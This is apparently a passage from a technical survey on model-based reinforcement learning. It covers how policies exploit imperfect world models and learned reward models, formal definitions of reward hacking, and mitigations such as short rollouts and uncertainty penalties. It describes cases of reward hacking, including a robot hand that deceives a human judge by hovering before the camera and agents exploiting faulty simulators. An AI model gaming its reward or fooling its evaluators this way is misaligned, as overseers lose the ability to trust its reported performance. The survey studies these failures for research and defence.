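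In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined the second source by using reinforcement learning to train video generators on scores from general-purpose video reward models. In some high-scoring videos, blur or shadows hid defects. Others had little motion, simplified the background or broke physical laws. In a separate test, two such reward models gave a positive score to all 60 clips that showed a failure or hid the outcome. Both models give graded scores, though, so a low positive score doesn't mean that the model rated the clip a success.

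Their alternative first describes what is visible in the video without knowing the task, then compares the description with the task's requirements. A final rule gives zero reward if the task failed or the video doesn't show whether it succeeded. Adding this rule cut wrongly rewarded clips from 48 to 0 with one underlying model and from 51 to 3 with another. The labels came from an automatic system, and the researchers had refined their method on the same clips, so new videos would be a harder test.

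A reward model can also work well on imagined rollouts. *Rollback* (2026) replayed the actions of eight failed robot episodes five times each in a world model, and the reward model marked none of the 40 rollouts as successful. However, the world model had been adapted to data that included those episodes, and no optimiser was choosing the actions. The result shows that false successes can be avoided on familiar data, but it doesn't show that they would stay rare as a policy changes.

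Chen and colleagues discount rewards when the video is unreliable. Their method targets errors in the video, so it can't correct a reward model that misjudges an accurate video.

### Over-optimising a reward model without a world model

Language models trained on human preferences use a learned reward without a world model. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm trains the language model to score highly on the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of optimising against a learned reward, with a large "gold" reward model standing in for people. The gold model labelled comparisons for training smaller proxy reward models, which then guided the optimisation.

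As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. When the software picked the best of n answers, the gain in gold score closely followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when n is about 1,400. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score started to fall later.

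Independent Gaussian noise could not have made the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In its theoretical model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log N, D), where N is the number of comparisons and D is the permitted divergence. The logarithm arises much as it does in the optimiser's curse, because N comparisons give the optimiser at most 2N answers to choose from.

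They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak gold scores well, though for the smallest proxy, log N fitted about as well as √log N. If the gain is proportional to √log N, a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly reports that retraining reward models on new feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

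### What the prediction loop adds

In both settings, optimisation takes a learned reward model's inputs away from its training data, and the model's systematic errors then steer the policy. A language model also generates its answer autoregressively, but the answer is the real output rather than a prediction of what will happen, so the user receives exactly the text that the reward model scored. If the score looks suspicious, a person can read the text and supply a better label.

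Engineers can't set up a hallucinated state on a robot, so they may be unable to check any of an imagined rollout that way. A person who labels the generated frames may also see a good grasp, as the labellers in the *DreamTrue* tests sometimes did. Better human feedback about the images would then reinforce the mistake.

The loop also lets the policy influence which states the reward model later scores. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that imagined data follow the current policy, so errors compound along the trajectories that policy chooses. A policy can therefore earn a false reward by choosing actions that make the world model wrongly predict success, without exploiting any flaw in the reward model.

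## How model exploitation relates to reward hacking

A policy that earns a false reward by steering a world model into a wrong prediction looks a lot like one that hacks its reward function. Two formal definitions make the resemblance precise and show its limits.

### Two definitions with the same form

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Take two reward functions in the same environment, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under each. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

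J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

In reward hacking, one reward usually represents what the designers want, and the other is the proxy they train on. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, the proxy was the game's score, which was higher for circling than for finishing the race.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the formula but fixes the reward and defines J₁ and J₂ as a policy's returns under two transition models, such as the real environment and a learned model of it. If some pair of policies satisfies the formula, the two models are exploitable. The careful and hasty grasps are such a pair, because the hasty one scores higher under the learned model (95% against 80%) but far lower in reality (5% against 80%). The paper calls any such disagreement a value inversion, whether a reward or a transition model causes it.

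Both definitions depend on which policies are available. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because even though it ignores the kitchen, it never ranks one set of rooms above another that the owner values more.

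The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, on nine days out of ten, earns an average of 0.9 under both the proxy and the owner's reward. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0 under the proxy and 1 for the owner, so the two rewards now rank these policies in opposite order.

### Why nearly every imperfect model is exploitable

Random choice has the same effect on world models. Suppose the robot can also grasp the cup from the side, which works 40% of the time in reality and 60% in the model. In both, the careful grasp works most often, followed by the sideways grasp and then doing nothing. Now suppose the robot chooses at random before each attempt, using the careful grasp with probability 5/8 and otherwise doing nothing. This works 50% of the time in both reality and the model, so it beats the sideways grasp in reality but not in the model.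 To avoid every such inversion, the model would have to get the relative spacing of the returns right as well as their order.

Skalse and colleagues used this mixing argument for rewards, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies it to transition models. In a long task, the argument works only if the policy remembers its coin toss. A robot that tosses once and then keeps going left or right along a corridor behaves very differently from one that tosses again at every step. For policies that depend only on the current state, the proof uses gradients instead.

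Suppose the cup is upright half the time and on its side the other half. Let p be the probability that the policy uses the better grip on an upright cup, and q the same for a fallen one. In reality the better grip adds 60 percentage points to the success rate for an upright cup and 20 for a fallen one. The model has these two numbers swapped. Leaving out a constant, the success rates are

real: 0.3p + 0.1q
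model: 0.1p + 0.3q

Raising p by 0.1 and lowering q by 0.1 increases real success by 2 points and reduces predicted success by 2 points. The policies before and after this change therefore form an inversion.

Here the real return has the gradient (0.3, 0.1) and the predicted return has (0.1, 0.3). Whenever two gradients point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. To rule out such changes, the gradients must point in the same direction at every policy in the set.

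The hard part of the proof shows that this exception requires the two models to rank all policies identically. It uses the fact that a policy's return is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities. For example, suppose a gripper earns 1 for each step it holds the cup. The policy uses a loose grip with probability p, and a loose grip drops the cup 10% of the time. With γ = 0.9, the return is 1/(0.1 + 0.09p). If two such ratios have parallel gradients throughout one small region, they have parallel gradients everywhere.

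The resulting theorem applies to any policy set that contains an open subset. On such a set, two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem also covers rewards, so it includes Skalse and colleagues' earlier result as a special case.

In the example with two grips, every policy is a point in a square with axes p and q. An open subset is a patch of that square with some area, however small, so from any point in it both probabilities can change slightly in any direction without leaving the patch. The four deterministic policies are the corners of the square and have no area, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

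Inversions also occur among good policies that a sensible algorithm could produce, because the set of near-optimal policies contains a patch too. The best policy here is p = q = 1, and lowering both probabilities by 0.01 reduces real success by only 0.4 points, so a small area next to that corner is near-optimal. The set of nearly deterministic policies, such as those that take one action at least 99% of the time in every state, also contains a patch.

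The theorem nevertheless proves less about practice than its title suggests. The model in the two-grip example is exploitable, but the real and predicted success rates are both highest at p = q = 1. An algorithm that follows the model's gradient raises both probabilities, improves real success at every step and ends at the best policy without ever exploiting the model.

Skalse and colleagues make the same point about rewards, writing that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition is symmetric, so it also counts policies that are excellent in reality but score badly on the proxy, which an optimiser of the proxy is unlikely to find. The definition ignores the size of differences in return too, so two policies whose returns differ by a billionth count as much as the careful and hasty grasps.

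### From exploitation to hacking, but not back

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows how to turn any case of exploitation into a case of hacking. Start with a policy π that does better in reality and a policy π′ that does better in the model. Run both in the real environment and count how often each one visits every combination of state and action, discounting later visits. Then define a new reward:

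R′ = (visits by π′) − (visits by π)

A policy's return is the sum of its visits, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Under R′, the return of π′ therefore exceeds that of π by the sum of the squared differences in their visits, which is always positive. Since π has the higher return under the true reward and π′ has the higher return under R′, the two rewards are hackable.

For the cup, ignoring discounting, the construction gives these numbers.

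| Event | Careful policy | Hasty policy | New reward R′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tries the careful grasp | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tries the hasty grasp | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds the cup | 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.75 |
| Misses the cup | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Under R′ the hasty policy earns about 1.68 and the careful one −1.45. No designer would write R′, because it rewards the robot for missing the cup. The construction uses only one fact about the model's predictions, which is that they favour π′. Reversing the sign of the true reward would have worked just as well. The reduction is correct, but it is weak evidence that the two failures are the same.

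For a single decision, a more natural translation is to assign a reward of 0.95 for attempting the hasty grasp and 0.80 for attempting the careful one, which reproduces the model's predictions exactly. Over longer tasks, a fixed reward generally can't reproduce the model's returns for every policy, because errors in the dynamics also change how often later states occur.

The reverse translation can fail completely. Suppose a robot can press a left or a right button. One reward pays 1 for each press of the left button, and the other pays 1 for each press of the right. The only policies are "always left" and "always right". With γ = 0.9, the first policy earns 10 under one reward and 0 under the other, and the second policy does the opposite, so the rewards are hackable. But no error about what happens after a press can change either policy's return, because each policy keeps pressing the same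 button whatever follows. No pair of transition models is exploitable here. (If the robot could choose a button according to the state, the transitions could matter again.)

### Finite sets of policies

Rewards and models also differ when there are only finitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward then has a non-constant alternative that ranks the policies differently but is still unhackable. They change the original reward gradually until two policies tie, just before their ranking would reverse. The reward at that point is unhackable.

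In the cleaning robot example, as the proxy's reward for cleaning the kitchen falls from 1 to 0, the proxy never ranks a choice that is worse for the owner above a better one. At 0, cleaning the kitchen makes no difference to the score. Below 0, the robot would score higher by leaving the kitchen dirty, which reverses the owner's ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition, omitted from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, because otherwise every pair of policies would tie at the same time.

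No such guarantee exists for transition models. The paper's counterexample has two states, each with one correct action that earns 1. It compares a policy that always acts correctly, one that always acts wrongly, and one that always takes the same action. With γ = 0.9, the first earns 10, the second 0, and the third between 0.5 and 9.5, whatever the transitions are. Every transition model therefore ranks them in the same order, so no safe model ranks them differently.

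No model of this environment, however inaccurate, could mislead a planner choosing among these three policies. The paper makes the example sound worse than it is by describing it as exploitation persisting in finite policy sets. The example lacks a safe model that ranks the policies differently from the real environment, but an engineer doesn't need one.

Ideally, the model would rank policies in the order of their real returns. With finitely many policies and no ties, a sufficiently accurate model does this. For example, if any two policies' real returns differ by at least 0.1 and the model's error for each policy is below 0.05, the ranking can't change. An open set of policies has no such margin, because it contains policies whose returns are arbitrarily close. It is an open question whether simple conditions can guarantee safe models with different rankings on finite sets, and according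 to the paper, such conditions probably don't exist.

### The safe horizon

To exclude negligible inversions, the paper introduces a tolerance, ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if some pair of policies differs by more than ε in one model and by more than ε the other way in the other. For rewards between 0 and 1, this can't happen if the effective horizon is at most

H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

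where δ is, as before, the largest one-step total variation distance between the two models.

The proof uses the simulation lemma, which says that the model's error in any policy's return is at most some bound B that grows with the horizon. An inversion larger than ε in both models requires errors on the two policies that add up to more than 2ε, so B must be larger than ε. H is the horizon at which B equals ε.

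For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. The safe horizon is 11 steps with δ = 0.01 and 101 steps with δ = 0.0001. A model that is a hundred times more accurate supports a horizon only about nine times as long.

No better formula is possible in general. Suppose a firm grip never drops the cup and a loose grip drops it at 1% of steps, but the model swaps these drop rates. At a horizon of 11, the firm grip actually earns 11 and the loose grip earns 10. The model predicts the reverse, so the inversion is exactly 1.

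The safe horizon grows slowly with accuracy partly because ε is fixed. A loss of 1 is 9% of the largest possible return at a horizon of 11, but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If the designer tolerates inversions of up to 10% of the largest possible return, the safe horizon grows roughly in proportion to accuracy, from about 12 steps to about 1,112.

For the cup task, a tolerance of 1 is useless because the total reward is never more than 1. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the formula allows 3.7 steps for δ = 0.01 and 32 steps for δ = 0.0001. These limits are too strict, because the theorem also covers tasks with rewards at every step. If the only reward comes after 12 steps and δ = 0.01, real and predicted success rates differ by at most 11 percentage points, by the coupling argument.

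The bound is also loose for many pairs of models. The paper gives examples in a three-state environment with a horizon of 10, using policies that take the first action with the same probability in every state. In one pair, the largest inversion was 0.66 and the bound was 8.79. In another, the largest inversion was 4.35 and the bound was 8.52. A third model, made by blending the real transitions with uniform randomness, had no inversions, although the bound was 5.58.

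A larger problem is that ε-exploitability can miss serious failures. Suppose the model predicts success rates of 81% for the hasty grasp and 80% for the careful one, while the real rates are 5% and 80%. The predicted rates differ by only 0.01, so with ε = 0.1 the pair doesn't count as an inversion. The planner still chooses the hasty grasp and loses 0.75. Staying within the safe horizon does limit this kind of loss to 2ε, because Lobel and Parr's limit on the planner's shortfall is 2B.

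Calculating the safe horizon also requires δ, which is a maximum over all states and actions and so can't be determined from logged robot data. One badly predicted state makes δ large, even if no sensible policy would reach it. When the environment and the model are both deterministic, even a one-millimetre error makes δ equal to 1, and with ε = 1 the safe horizon is then only two steps. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, which doesn't usefully describe camera images and arm movements. The formula is of little use for setting a working limit for a video model, though it does state the trade-off between accuracy and horizon precisely.

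### Whether exploitation counts as reward hacking

One argument for treating model exploitation as reward hacking is that in both cases the agent optimises a stand-in for the return people care about. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, take this broad view and count the training environment, along with the reward, as part of a task's specification. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground, which the simulator's faulty physics allowed. By this standard, a learned world model used for training is also part of the specification.

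Some roboticists already describe model exploitation as reward hacking. *PlayWorld* (2026), a paper on learning video models from a robot's undirected play, reports that several policies partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned high predicted reward. The paper calls this "reward hacking" within the model.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking in a way that fits this view better than the definition based on inversions. They argue that Skalse and colleagues' standard for a safe proxy is too strict to be useful, since over all policies essentially only a rescaled version of the true reward meets it. Their definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised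 for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

In their traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when cars drive normally. The autonomous cars optimised for average speed blocked a motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited. The true reward, based on commute times, fell from −2,280 to −57,380. In their other four test environments, training on the proxy alone also led to a lower true reward than the base policy.

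Laidlaw and colleagues' definition can also apply to a world model, with predicted success as the proxy. Suppose the starting policy uses the careful grasp 60% of the time, uses the hasty one 10% of the time, and closes the gripper on empty air the remaining 30%. The correlation between predicted and real success rates over these actions is about 0.75, so predicted success looks like a good proxy. Optimising it makes the policy use the hasty grasp every time, which lowers the real success rate from 48.5% to 5%. This is therefore reward hacking under the definition.

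The two formal definitions can disagree about the same training run. In the *WoVR* experiments, training in a video model that was never updated still raised real success by about 26 points. The video model was almost certainly exploitable by the inversion definition, since it was imperfect and the set of possible policies was large. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, no hacking occurred, because the policy ended up better than it started. Their definition is closer to what a robot's owner cares about, but it doesn't carry over exactly to long tasks, because it compares two rewards over the same state visits, and an error in the dynamics changes which states the policy visits.

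Other writers use the term more narrowly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* defines it as exploiting imperfections in learned reward signals, which leaves out errors about transitions. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a LessWrong post, argues that the term already covers two things, "misspecified-reward exploitation" and "task gaming". In misspecified-reward exploitation, a system earns high reward through a strategy that its developers would not have wanted the reward function to favour. The hasty grasp doesn't fit this description well, because the developers do want the reward function to favour a held cup, and the problem is that the cup isn't actually being held.

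### What real feedback does

The main argument for keeping the terms separate is that in model exploitation, the objective is right but the learned model of the world is wrong. Training on real experience therefore discourages model exploitation but reinforces reward hacking. A robot that tries the hasty grasp on a real cup usually misses and gets no reward, so further training makes the grasp less likely. The CoastRunners boat does get points for circling in the real game, so it learns to circle more.

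The earlier example of training in imagination shows how strong the correction can be. Forty updates in the model raised the share of hasty grasps from 10% to 98%. If the same algorithm used the real success rates instead, eight updates would bring the share back to 10%, because the real difference between the grasps is five times the predicted one. (This assumes that the algorithm knows both success rates. A policy that tries the careful grasp only once in 45 attempts would learn more slowly.)

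Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, deliberately use exploitation to repair their models. They train policies in a world model until some earn artificially high returns, run those policies on the real robot, and retrain the model on what happens. They did this seven times for a humanoid that had to lift a box by its handle, which suggests that fixing one error often left others to exploit. These targeted rounds supplied 4.4 of the 20.9 hours of training data.

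Hacking a faulty reward can't be fixed this way. Someone has to notice the problem and change the reward.

Feedback about imagined rollouts can reinforce model exploitation, even when it comes from people. *RENEW* gives the example of a maze in which one predicted path reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, and another takes seven steps around it. A person asked which path is better at the task may well choose the one through the wall, but would probably reject it if asked which is more realistic.

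The method in that paper retrains the dynamics model to fit answers to the second question. It adds up the model's log-probabilities for each step of a path, and treats the difference between two paths' totals as the log-odds that a person finds the first more realistic. On ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2% when the software selected the steps where it was least certain, and to 93.2% when it selected steps at random. A program with access to the true maze supplied these answers, so the test doesn't show how well people would do. Learning the dynamics from nothing took about a million comparisons to match training on 1,000 recorded transitions.

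Real feedback can also be wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the person judging it thought it had grasped the object. The person was misjudging real movements, and more of the same feedback would have reinforced this behaviour.

Feedback can also correct some reward errors. *reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning*, another LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical perfect reward signal that takes too many resources to consult all the time. Engineers train a reward model to approximate it, and the agent finds unfamiliar situations that the reward model overrates. This is reward hacking by almost any definition, but consulting the true signal would expose it, just as a real attempt exposes the hasty grasp.

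The useful distinction is therefore whether a correct signal is available to train on, which doesn't correspond to the distinction between rewards and transition models.

| Behaviour | Where the error is | Signal from a real attempt | Effect of more real training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hasty grasp | World model | Low | Discourages it |
| Overrated unfamiliar situation | Reward model, with a correct signal to consult | Low | Discourages it |
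| Circling in CoastRunners | Game score used as the reward | High | Encourages it |
| Hand in front of the camera | Human judgement | High | Encourages it |

By this test, model exploitation is easier to correct than reward hacking, as long as someone runs the policy in the real environment and uses the result. But the correction comes only after the attempt. The same post points out that an agent may find a plan in its world model without ever trying it, and that carrying it out once could be catastrophic. For example, a robot can learn from a failed attempt to grasp a cup, but the attempt may already have broken the cup.

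## Short rollouts and penalties for uncertainty

Real experience corrects a policy only after it has acted, so engineers also try to limit in advance how much the policy can gain from the model's errors. This matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from a fixed log and no new data can correct the model during training.

### Many short rollouts from real states

Imagined rollouts can be shorter than the task itself, which may last 1,000 steps. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which replaces a few long rollouts with many short ones. The robot acts with its current policy and stores every step, and the software regularly refits the model to this log. The software then picks stored states at random, runs the current policy from each for k steps in the model, and trains the policy and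 a value function on the results. In the paper's experiments, it ran 400 imagined rollouts and made 20 to 40 policy updates for each real step.

Since each rollout branches off from a real state, errors can compound for only k steps. (*WoVR*'s keyframe starts apply the same idea to one chosen moment per task.) Janner and colleagues prove a limit on how far the real return can fall below the return of this branched scheme. With h for the effective horizon and r_max for the largest reward, it simplifies to

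2r_max × (γᵏε_π h² + kε_m h)

Here ε_π is the largest total variation distance between the current policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's average one-step error on the current policy's states. The first term accounts for starting from states that an older policy visited, and it shrinks as rollouts get longer. The second accounts for model error, which grows with every step.

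Adding a step to a k-step rollout lowers the bound as long as γᵏε_π is greater than ε_m, where ε_π is the policy's change and ε_m is the model's error. With γ = 0.99, the bound is lowest at 69 steps if the model's error is half the policy's change, and at 11 steps if it is 90%. If the model's error is larger than the policy's change, the bound is lowest at zero steps.

An earlier version of the bound always gave zero as the best rollout length, which means not using the model at all. It assumed that the model's error on the new policy's states could exceed its error on the old ones by 2ε_π. Janner and colleagues measured how the error grew as a policy changed, and found that it grew more slowly when the model had more training data. The case for using a model therefore rests on this measurement and not on the proof.

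MBPO raised the rollout length k from 1 to 15 during training on a simulated one-legged hopper, and from 1 to 25 on a humanoid. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit on the hopper. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for the policy to learn effectively. On the four-legged Ant robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match what soft actor-critic, the model-free algorithm it builds on, achieved in 3 million. The hopper policy's returns in the model closely followed its real returns, and across the tasks the models tended to underestimate returns.

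Short rollouts limit compounding errors, but they don't prevent every kind of exploitation. If the model starts from a real image and wrongly predicts that the hasty grasp will work, one imagined step is enough to reinforce that grasp. MBPO can recover because the robot soon tries the grasp and adds the failure to the log. An offline method can't recover this way because it collects no new data.

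### What the value function has to supply

A rollout that stops after k steps says nothing about later rewards, so a learned value function Q has to estimate them. The training target for the first action is

r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r̂ₖ₋₁ + γᵏQ(ŝₖ, aₖ)

If the reward is the same at every step and γ = 0.99, Q supplies 99% of this total for k = 1, 86% for k = 15 and 13% for k = 200. In the cup task, a five-step rollout that starts twelve steps before the grasp contains no reward. The policy learns to reach for the cup only after many updates have passed the value of a held cup back through overlapping rollouts.

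MBPO's short rollouts differ from the short planning horizons that Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues recommended for inaccurate models. Their planner gives distant rewards less weight, while MBPO keeps them at full weight and estimates them. Short rollouts also don't bring a task within the safe horizon of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, because that horizon depends on the discount factor, not on rollout length.

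### Several models instead of one

PILCO, Deisenroth and Rasmussen's pendulum-balancing method, uses a Gaussian process as its model. A Gaussian process gives each prediction as a range, which is narrow near the recorded data and wide far from it. PILCO carries the whole range into the next prediction, so uncertainty builds up along the rollout, and it picks the policy that performs best on average over that range. The computation for a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of recorded steps, which makes it impractical for large logs.

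For larger problems, researchers use an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on different random samples of the log from different starting parameters. The networks' predictions are similar where data are plentiful and tend to differ elsewhere. Each network can also predict how much an outcome varies by chance, as when a cup sometimes slips. More data reduces the differences between the networks' predictions but not the random variation in outcomes.

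Two methods from 2018 made ensembles popular. PETS, by Kurtland Chua and colleagues, searches for action sequences with the cross-entropy method and scores each one by its average predicted return across the ensemble. Model-ensemble TRPO, by Thanard Kurutach and colleagues, trains a policy on steps simulated by randomly chosen ensemble members and stops when further updates no longer raise the return in most members.

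Averaging helps because it removes some of the error that an optimiser could select. In the earlier example of 100 plans with long rollouts, the chosen plan had a true value of 0.89. Choosing by the average of five models with independent errors of the same size raises this to 1.14. But models trained on the same log also share mistakes. If they share half of the error variance, five models raise the value only to 0.99, and adding more models could not raise it above 1.02.

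### A penalty on the reward

Averaging treats an uncertain plan like a certain one with the same expected result. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, make the policy pay for uncertainty. They train it on the reward

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where r̂ is the predicted reward, u is the estimated uncertainty about what follows, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

A policy's real return exactly equals its imagined return minus a correction at each imagined step. The correction is γ times the amount by which the model overstates the value of the next state. Nobody can compute it, because it depends on real values. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the overstatement is at most h times the total variation error. So if u is always at least as large as that error and λ = γh, the penalised return is never higher than the real one.

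The learned policy's real return is therefore at least J(π) − 2λε_u(π) for every policy π, where J(π) is the real return of π and ε_u(π) is the discounted total of u along π's imagined rollouts. So the learned policy should do about as well as any policy whose results the model can predict with little uncertainty, which normally includes the policy that produced the log.

Taken literally, this penalty is far too severe. With γ = 0.99, λ would be 99, and a one-step error of 0.01 would subtract 0.99 from the reward at each step, which is almost the maximum reward for a step. Yu and colleagues instead set λ by hand. For u they use the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts, and they acknowledge that this choice has no theoretical guarantee. This spread includes randomness in the outcomes themselves, so the method penalises random outcomes even when the model predicts their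 odds exactly.

The penalty can reverse a choice, as in this example with invented uncertainties. Suppose that besides the careful and hasty grasps, the robot can lift the cup by its handle, a grasp that works 90% of the time but rarely appears in the log.

| Grasp | Real success | Predicted success | Uncertainty | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 80% | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
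| Hasty | 5% | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| By the handle | 90% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Without a penalty, the planner picks the hasty grasp. With λ = 1 it picks the careful one, and real success rises from 5% to 80%. The planner switches only when λ is above 0.54, so λ = 0.5 is slightly too weak. The handle grasp is the best choice, but no value of λ selects it, because the penalty depends on how unfamiliar a plan is and the handle grasp is as unfamiliar as the hasty one.

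### A state that ends the rollout

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) trains four models and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If that distance exceeds a threshold, it instead treats the state and action as unknown and moves the imagined rollout to an artificial state called HALT, where the rollout stays and receives a low reward at every step. A policy trained in this altered model learns to avoid unknown states and actions.

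They prove that no policy's return in the altered model can exceed its real return by more than a small amount, provided the model is accurate wherever it counts as known. The possible loss in return depends on how soon the best policy in the real environment would take an unknown action. If it first does so at step T, the possible loss is proportional to γᵀ. With γ = 0.9, that is 0.28 times the maximum loss for T = 12 and about 0.005 times for T = 50.

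In tests by Kidambi and colleagues, a policy trained in an unprotected model often improved at first and then got worse within a few hundred updates, which they took as a sign that it was over-exploiting the model. With halting, the policy improved almost steadily, and its return in the altered model never rose far above its real return.

MOPO's penalty lets a policy take a few uncertain actions and return to familiar states, while MOReL ends the rollout at the first uncertain action. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that engineers can also combine the penalty with early termination. A variant in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the rollout with a reward of zero instead of a large penalty. This discourages uncertain actions only when ordinary rewards are positive. If a task gives a reward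 of -1 per step until it is finished, a policy could score higher by taking an uncertain action to end the rollout early.

It is also unclear how much of MOReL's performance comes from the design described in its paper. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that MOReL's published code had no HALT state and calculated the threshold differently from the MOReL paper.

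### Where penalties go wrong

The standard benchmark D4RL provides logs of simulated robots and scores policies so that random behaviour gets about 0 and an expert about 100. In Yu and colleagues' paper, their method, MOPO, averaged 36.7 over twelve logs, compared with 23.5 for MBPO without a penalty. The largest gain, from 9.7 to 63.3, was for a two-legged runner whose log included expert behaviour. But on the hopper log that included expert behaviour, the penalty lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7, while imitating the log scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance that the log contains.

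Shared errors are the most serious weakness, because the penalty is small when all the models make the same mistake. In the gripper example, the recorded speeds went up to 0.3 and a straight line fitted them well, although closing at full speed was worthless. Five straight lines fitted to five samples of that data would have almost the same slope, so they would all predict that full speed is best, and the penalty would be close to zero. In the grasping example, if the models disagreed about the hasty grasp by only 0.03 instead of 0.30, λ would have to exceed 15 to rule it out.

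The search can make this worse by choosing plans on which the models happen to agree. That is a reason to also use a different kind of evidence, such as the round-trip check on a plan's actions.

Setting λ is hard because the most obvious measure of success, the gap between imagined and simulated returns, is misleading. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) trained walking policies for the ANYmal D robot with several values of λ. A larger λ narrowed this gap but also lowered the imagined reward. A small gap alone doesn't make a policy good, since a robot that stands still can have a very predictable return.

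### Staying close to recorded behaviour

A model or value function is less likely to be wrong when the policy acts much like the one that produced the log. Several model-free methods enforce this similarity directly. BEAR restricts the policy to actions that the recorded policy could plausibly have taken, and BRAC penalizes the difference between the two policies' action probabilities. Dreamer 4 applies the same idea inside a world model by penalizing the policy for moving away from its imitator.

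Keeping the policy close to the logged actions works well when the log is narrow but competent. On a log from a half-trained two-legged walker, one version of BRAC scored 81.3 and MOPO 17.8. The constraint works badly when the task requires behaviour that isn't in the log. Yu and colleagues took recordings of the simulated runner and changed the reward to require jumping while running. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO reached 4,017 and unpenalised MBPO 2,971, but the best of the constrained methods reached only 1,070. MOPO penalises uncertainty, so it can learn new behaviour wherever the model generalises well, whereas the constrained methods keep the policy close to the logged actions even there.

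Another approach is to learn a generative model of whole trajectories and plan by sampling from it. Diffuser, a 2022 method by Michael Janner and colleagues, starts with random noise in place of every state and action in a plan and removes the noise in stages. A second network steers the plan towards high reward during this process. Diffuser produces all the steps together instead of feeding each prediction into the next, and its plans tend to resemble recorded behaviour. The steering strength plays much the same role as λ, since strong steering can produce plans unlike anything in the log.

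Even a perfect model of trajectories can mislead a planner when outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose a log contains 1,900 hasty grasps, of which 95 succeeded, and 100 careful ones, of which 80 succeeded. A planner that samples from the successful trajectories will choose a hasty grasp 54% of the time, because 95 of the 175 successes were hasty. Its plans would succeed only about 39% of the time. To avoid this, the planner has to compare actions by how likely each is to succeed, rather than by how often each appears among the successes.

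### Failure with a perfect model

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether model error is the whole problem by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and leaving the rest of the training procedure unchanged. They used MOBILE, a leading penalty method, for comparison. The penalties of MOBILE, MOPO and MOReL all become zero when there is no uncertainty, so the result applies to all three.

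| Robot and log | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
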